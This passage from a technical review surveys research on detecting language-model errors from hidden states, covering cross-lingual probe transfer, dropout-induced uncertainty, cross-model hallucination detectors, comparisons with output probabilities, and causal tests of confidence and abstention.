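The loss was small for Spanish and reached 0.23 for Japanese on MKQA. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that probes generally transfer better between more similar languages, but there are exceptions. On MKQA, the French probe worked better in Russian than in English.

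Calibration was less dependable. On Global-MMLU in Russian, the French probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42, compared with about 0.14 for a Russian probe. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that calibration suffers when the model's accuracy differs between the two languages. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's accuracy in French (27%) was closer to its accuracy in Russian (22%) than in English (40%), yet the French probe's ECE in English was only 0.24. Using the last token of the question instead lowered the Russian ECE to 0.21 but reduced AUROC from 0.72 to 0.68.

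Removing the middle layers from the probe generally hurt transfer, while removing some later layers improved it. The later layers probably contain more information specific to French. These results fit earlier evidence that the middle layers of multilingual models represent different languages in similar ways.

However, length-normalised probability needs no labels and ranked answers about as well as the French probe. On MKQA it scored 0.81 in Spanish and 0.79 in Russian, both within 0.01 of the probe, and 0.81 in Japanese, far above the probe's 0.64. The probe had a clearer advantage in calibration, as the raw probabilities had an ECE between 0.56 and 0.62 in those three languages.

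### Making a model uncertain on purpose

A capable model can create a different shortage of training data. If it answers nearly every available question correctly, a probe has few errors to learn from. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, make a copy of the model worse so that it fails on easy questions:

1. Collect 1,000 easy questions, mostly about science or common sense. The original models answered over 90% of them correctly.
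2. Impair a copy of the model. One way is dropout, which sets randomly chosen values in the attention layers to zero. Another is unlearning, which here means training the copy to become worse at easy science questions.
3. Train a probe on the impaired copy's hidden states to predict whether its answers are correct.
4. Apply the probe to the original model's hidden states on hard questions.

The original model's answers don't change. Hager and colleagues impair the copy by the amount that makes the probe's confidence vary most on easy questions, so they need no hard examples to choose the setting. Too much impairment makes the copy a poor substitute for the original. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine similarity between the copy's hidden states and the original's fell from 0.91 at a dropout rate of 4% to 0.49 at 24%.

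The table compares ordinary probes with probes trained with dropout, both applied after the answer. GPQA contains difficult science questions written by experts, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE: ordinary | ECE: dropout | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 55% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
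| GPQA, Gemma 3 12B | 32% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 68% | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B | 53% | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Dropout improved calibration in every row but lowered AUROC in five of the six. The probe became less overconfident on hard questions without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same happened on open-ended maths problems with Llama, where ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.18 and AUROC from 0.77 to 0.69.

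A few labelled hard questions might improve calibration more than dropout training does, because they let us estimate the model's accuracy and use it as the confidence for every answer. If a model is right 25% of the time, a constant confidence of 0.25 gives a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Llama's dropout-trained probe scored 0.23 on GPQA, which is worse. By the same calculation, using the model's accuracy as a constant confidence would beat the dropout-trained probe in four of the six rows. The accuracy estimate needn't be precise, since an error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the Brier score. A constant can't rank answers, but the dropout-trained probes often didn't rank them well either.

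Dropout can also worsen calibration on easy questions. On a set of school science questions, it raised ECE from 0.05 to 0.20 for Llama and from 0.01 to 0.18 for Phi-4, though ECE fell slightly for Gemma. Unlearning usually harmed calibration less on these questions. Hager and colleagues don't report a probe trained on hard questions, so it is unclear how far training on artificial uncertainty falls short of training on real uncertainty.

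### Detectors for a new model

A probe fitted to one model's hidden states generally gives meaningless results on another's. The hidden states may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position can have a different role. Attention heads at the same layer and position can also behave differently across models. *LEMON* compared lookback ratios in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Over 104 hallucinated words that appeared in both models' answers, the ratios at matching layers and heads had an average correlation of only 0.07.

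The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. *LEMON* therefore trains a detector that gives the same result however the heads are ordered. The best version for hallucinations works as follows:

1. Divide the answer into windows of eight tokens and treat the whole prompt as one further unit.
2. Link the units wherever attention between their tokens exceeds 0.1, and record the weights for every layer and head. Add the probabilities of the answer tokens.
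3. Apply the same small neural network to the values from each head, passing information along the links and then along the answer.
4. Average the results over all heads and layers, and convert the average into a score for each window.

The researchers trained the detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. The task was to find unsupported text in RAGTruth answers. These are average AUROC values over the six models and three types of task:

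| Method | AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.514 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios, after matching similar heads | 0.571 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.598 |
| The new detector | 0.694 |
| The new detector without token probabilities | 0.656 |

A version of the network that depended on the heads' positions scored only 0.587, so ignoring their order seems essential. Training on one model instead of five lowered the average to 0.669, which suggests that even a single well-labelled model is useful.

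The detector also outperformed token probability on average when the task changed to answering questions without a supplied document, scoring 0.677 across ten further models compared with 0.538. Each of these tests used at most 100 answers, and token probability did better on one model, Phi-4 mini.

The drop in score from having no labels from the new model is harder to estimate. The detector scored 0.749 on Llama 2 7B and 0.755 on Llama 2 13B, which is 0.04 and 0.11 below TPA, which did have such labels. The comparison is inexact because TPA judged whole answers, while the new detector judged windows of eight tokens. Labeling errors may also have lowered the measured scores, because the labels for three of the six models came from Qwen2.5 32B, which often flagged statements that the document supported.

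The advantage of borrowing a detector shrinks quickly as labels become available. *LEMON* adapted a version of the detector to each new model and compared it with a lookback-ratio detector trained on the same labels. The adapted detector scored 0.022 higher with ten labelled answers, but the two were about equal with more.

A developer can also avoid the problem by keeping the old detector together with the model it was trained on, and having that model process the new model's text. Srey and colleagues tried this with claims by Qwen3 8B. The internal-variance probe trained on the benchmark averaged 0.687 on the eight other sets when Qwen3 4B processed the claims, 0.643 when Gemma 3 12B did, and 0.681 with Qwen3 8B's own internal values. For Gemma's claims, using Qwen3 4B instead of Gemma raised the score from 0.591 to 0.629. The smaller model has to process every answer, but the developer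 needs neither new labels nor access to the new model's internal values.

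## Do internal signals add to output probabilities, and do they track truth?

Probes on hidden states often do no better than scores based on output probabilities when the test data differ from the probes' training data. This can seem odd, because the model computes those probabilities from its hidden states, so they can't contain any information about an answer that the hidden states lack.

### What each step of the computation discards

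Liang and colleagues build a general argument on this point. They distinguish four places to look for uncertainty, in the order in which they arise:

1. the updates from individual attention heads and feed-forward layers
2. the hidden state, which is the sum of those updates
3. the output probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden state
4. the probabilities of different meanings, which a researcher gets by grouping answers that mean the same

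The contributions of a model's parts determine its last hidden state, which determines its output probabilities, but each step loses information. The hidden state is the sum of the contributions, so it doesn't show what each part contributed, just as a total of 10 could come from 6 and 4 or from 7 and 3. Most models then rescale the last hidden state to a standard length before computing the logits, so the hidden states (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, give identical output probabilities. If right answers tended to have longer hidden states, a probe could use that length, but a method limited to the output probabilities could not.

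Discarding information matters only if it is relevant. A researcher who wants to measure how widely a model spreads its probability across different meanings loses nothing by ignoring the wording. The step from the last hidden state to the probabilities discards little information. Llama 3.1 8B computes about 128,000 probabilities from 4,096 numbers, and those probabilities are generally enough to recover the hidden state, except for its length as a vector. A method discards much more when it reduces the probabilities to one number, such as token entropy. Hidden states from the middle layers can also contain information that later layers overwrite.

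Hidden states contain more information than output probabilities, but a probe needs labelled answers to find the relevant pattern among thousands of numbers, most of which concern other things. Token entropy can be computed without labels. By this reasoning, output probabilities could give the better detector when labels are scarce.

### How much do hidden states add?

Liang and colleagues tested the argument by giving a probe more and more inputs. It began with features of the greedy answer and 20 sampled answers, grouped by meaning. The researchers then added output probabilities, hidden states and component updates in turn. PopQA asks about facts of varying popularity. These are the AUROC values for predicting correctness:

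| Dataset and model | Meanings | Plus output probabilities | Plus hidden states | Plus component updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
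| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.036 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model on open questions, and by at most 0.008 everywhere else. In a few cases, the AUROC fell when the probe received more inputs. Adding inputs can't remove information, so the probe must have failed to make good use of the information available.

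The baseline uses 20 extra samples for every question. The table doesn't show how much hidden states would add to the probabilities of a single answer, which is the comparison that matters to a developer who doesn't have the compute for extra samples.

On the instruction-tuned Qwen model, hidden states helped most with confident errors. The researchers also split the model's last hidden state into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that barely does. The second part predicted correctness well alone, but adding it to the first part hardly improved the prediction, so much of the signal inside the model duplicates information that also reaches the output.

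Other work finds gains of a similar size, but on different types of question. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a combined output baseline for a Qwen and a Llama model. This raised the AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, a format where Liang and colleagues found almost no gain. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, the AUROC rose by only 0.002 and 0.004. That task left little room for improvement, because the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen.

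*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with prompt features as predictors of whether an answer was correct. The prompt features included the question's category, which largely determined its difficulty. Hidden states improved prediction accuracy by 2.4 percentage points overall but lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure questions. Both changes were within the variation between test splits.

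These gains are much smaller than the in-domain gap of about 0.25 that *From Signals to Transfer* reports between hidden states and token entropy. A probe can easily outperform one weak output score and still add little to a good combination of output scores.

### Ranking answers to the same question

Most tests pool answers to many questions, so a detector can do well just by recognising hard ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid this by comparing only answers to the same question. For each question they compute

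K = share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has the higher score

K is like an AUROC for a single question. If a score based on hidden states gives a higher K than every score based on output probabilities, the model is said to have hidden knowledge.

In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows three scores for six candidate answers:

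| Answer | Label | Sequence probability | Asking the model whether it is true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

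The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 1. That is 60% higher than the best output score's K of 0.625, and Gekhman and colleagues report their results as relative gaps like this one. But a perfect ranking within one question doesn't give a usable confidence score. All six of the probe's confidences are below 0.5, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the right answers along with the wrong ones.

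The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had a language model label them all. They trained a linear probe on questions that shared no people, products or answers with the test set, so that it couldn't learn the test facts in training.

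The probe gave a higher K than any of three output scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40% overall, with 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller test with Qwen3 32B and 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%. The best output score always came from asking the model whether an answer was true. This score did particularly well for Llama, which explains that model's small gap.

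The gaps are this large partly because the probe learned from labelled answers, while the three output scores used no labels. The definition of hidden knowledge also requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and nobody can test them all. Still, the probe can't be succeeding only by recognising easy questions, because the design compares answers to the same question.

The practical benefit was modest. With greedy decoding, the three smaller models answered an average of 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. Choosing a correct answer whenever one had been sampled would have raised it to 44.3%.

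For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, choosing by probe score would have been right 32.0% of the time. A detector can't use this, because it only receives answers that the model generates.

### Giving both sides the same labels

A fairer comparison trains the output score on the same labels as the probe. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) makes this comparison for a related target, whether irrelevant details change a model's confidence. One of its physics problems asks for the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second, and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the log-probability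 of that answer fell by 1.03 between the first version and the last, so its probability fell by almost two-thirds.

The researchers built 155 families of four such prompts and used a symbolic solver to prove that the detail couldn't affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if the log-probability dropped by at least 0.5. By this definition, Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families and Llama 3.1 8B on 32. They then tried to predict Qwen's sensitivity before it answered, using 135 of the families:

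| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states at layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Probe trained to predict correctness instead | 0.766 |
| Token entropy, fitted to the same labels | 0.727 |
| Nine output and prompt measurements combined | 0.705 |
| The nine measurements plus hidden states | 0.772 |
| Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.480 |

The probe scored 0.033 higher than fitted entropy (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.141), and adding hidden states to the nine measurements raised the score by 0.067 (−0.001 to 0.137). Neither result establishes an advantage, even though Mishra and colleagues chose the best of 28 layers, which favours the probe. But with only 135 families, the test could easily have missed a real advantage of 0.05. If the researchers had compared the probe only with a predictor based on the words in the prompt, as many papers do, its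 lead would have been 0.11 and would have looked convincing.

When a score based on hidden states outperforms output probabilities, the lead is harder to interpret if only the hidden-state score was fitted to labels. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 labelled questions and subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the hidden state for the right one. They used the resulting direction to choose between candidate answers. On two sets of exam questions, this method was up to 32.0 percentage points more accurate than choosing the candidate with the highest log-probability. On TruthfulQA, the lead was 38.1 to 51.8 points.

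These leads don't show that hidden states beat the best available output score, because the log-probability score used no labels and depends on how a candidate is worded as well as on what the model has learned. When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to judge single answers, the AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

The larger lead on TruthfulQA fits the evidence that hidden states help most when a model is confidently wrong. But the benchmark's correct answers often deny a popular belief, so the direction may reflect that style.

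### Recall or truth

A probe can predict correctness without detecting truth. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that a model's hidden states must contain information about whether it will refuse a question, because its computation determines whether it refuses. Correctness also depends on facts outside the model, so the hidden states need not represent it.

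*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2026) argues that probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject. For example, a model might wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Because the training data link Obama closely to Chicago, the model may produce this answer in much the same way as it would produce a true fact. If the model instead invents a birthplace for somebody it has hardly encountered, it has little to recall, and its hidden states should look different.

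To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences based on facts from Wikidata. They then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. They called a wrong answer an associated error if its shift was larger than the average for right answers, and an unassociated error otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

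They trained and tested detectors separately on each kind of error, always with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These are the AUROC values:

| Signal | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
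| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal worked well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. The difference seems to come from how similar the hidden states of Llama's last token are to one another. From the middle layers on, information about the subject makes these hidden states increasingly different, both for right answers and for associated errors. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity within each of these two groups had fallen to about 0.2. The hidden states for unassociated errors mostly reflected the sentence template, so their similarity was still about 0.5 and they formed a cluster that a probe can easily recognise.

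Unassociated errors were more common for less popular subjects, which complicates the result. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's completions were unassociated errors and 5% were right. Among the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were right. A detector could therefore catch most unassociated errors by identifying obscure names, and the number of Wikipedia page views alone reached an AUROC of 0.87.

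Hidden states seem to contain some information about truth beyond recall, but far less than their results on mixed errors suggest. The conclusion that they reflect recall instead of truth is therefore somewhat too strong for this evidence. The cut-off for associated errors is the average dependence on the subject among right answers, so many right answers depended less on the subject than these errors did. Any detector of recall should fail on such an extreme group, yet hidden states reached 0.69 and 0.63, while answer probability was slightly worse than chance. The probe on the last token also used only the last layer, which is seldom the best one. On errors that a model repeats in every sample, the probes of Tan and colleagues reached 0.79.

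Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's mistakes here. They may be more common in ordinary use, because people tend to ask about well-known subjects.

The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. The model could learn to recognise when it lacked knowledge, but it couldn't learn a general sign of a false association. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, 28% of those that led to associated errors, and 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, its refusal rate on new questions that led to such errors rose to only 33%.

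The choice of false statements can hide this problem. A detector might reject Azaria and Mitchell's false statement about hydrogen's atomic number because it is implausible, and still miss a believable mistake.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, made the test more realistic. They sampled more plausible true and false sentences from tables and turned question-answering datasets into true and false statements based on the tested model's own answers. With two open models, they only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and detectors still generalised poorly to the statements based on the models' answers. Azaria and Mitchell had already seen a similar drop in performance on a model's own statements.

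### Another model's hidden states

If a probe detects something that only the probed model has, it should predict that model's errors better than a probe on another model's hidden states. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave each question to all three models and saved each model's hidden state at the question's last token. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on those of Qwen and Gemma. They also tried a text embedding model.

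Over all questions, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would answer correctly. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a sign that Gemma will succeed is usually a sign that Llama will too.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. Probes on the model's own hidden states did better than probes on the other model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they had no advantage on maths.

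The factual advantage was small. In a later comparison that added Qwen3 32B as a competitor, the three smaller models' lead in AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. The researchers also report each lead as a share of the gap between the competitor's score and a perfect one, which implies that the AUROC of a model's own probe was only about 0.50 to 0.57, averaged over layers. The hidden states contained some private information about these questions, but a developer could hardly have used it to decide which answers to trust.

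These disagreements are hard cases by design, and the probes used hidden states from the question, before the model had answered. Hidden states at the end of the answer might contain more model-specific information. Kadavath and colleagues also found only a small model-specific signal when they compared two models.

Ashuach and colleagues cite Cheang and colleagues' work as a challenge to the idea that models have private knowledge of their own correctness, but the two accounts overlap. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which Ashuach and colleagues interpret as the model retrieving facts from its own memory. Cheang and colleagues also think that probes detect successful retrieval. The lack of an advantage in maths may be because the structure of a problem determines its difficulty for every model.

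### Does confidence affect what a model does?

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. A probe can find a pattern in the hidden states that the rest of the model does not use, so researchers have to change the hidden states to learn whether the pattern has any effect.

To find the source of Qwen's sensitivity to irrelevant details, Mishra and colleagues disabled four attention heads at layer 16 on 20 strongly sensitive problem families. The model's confidence then no longer dropped when the distracting detail changed, and usually rose instead. One head accounted for almost all of the effect. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and accuracy on 40 other families stayed about the same.

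Adding the probe's learned direction to the hidden states had a weaker effect. It made only 37% of insensitive problems sensitive, even at twice the probe's normal scale. The pattern that best predicts a behaviour may therefore be only part of its cause. Disabling heads in the same way had no reliable effect in Llama or in a DeepSeek reasoning model.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use confidence when they decide not to answer. They turned SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options and ran the experiment in four phases:

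1. The model had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the calibrated probability of its choice and then asked it to state its confidence.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers changed the model's hidden states while it made this choice.
4. They told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold, and varied that threshold.

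GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model took part in the study, but the third phase used only Gemma. For the second phase, the researchers fitted a formula of the same kind as a probe:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

The confidence comes from the first phase, when the model could not abstain. Suppose β₀ is 5, β₁ is −10 and difficulty has no effect. The model is then equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 0.5. At a confidence of 0.64 it abstains 20% of the time, and at 0.29 it abstains 89% of the time.

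Confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on abstention as alternatives such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. The model's stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after accounting for its output probabilities, which is surprising because stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The hidden state just before the answer contained more information about confidence than either measure. Here internal signals add information about the model's behaviour that output probabilities lack, but not about the truth of its answers.

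For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues selected 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred one only weakly. They subtracted the second group's average hidden state from the first's. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained less often when they added a small multiple of this difference to its hidden states, and more often when they subtracted it. In a further analysis, they attributed most of the effect to a shift of probability between abstaining and the four answers, and less of it to a change in the threshold.

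This is good evidence that something like confidence controls abstention in Gemma, but the method partly guarantees the result. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. Their direction therefore partly represents a preference for or against abstaining, and adding it would change the abstention rate even if Gemma had no general representation of confidence. The direction also can't represent truth, since Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly.
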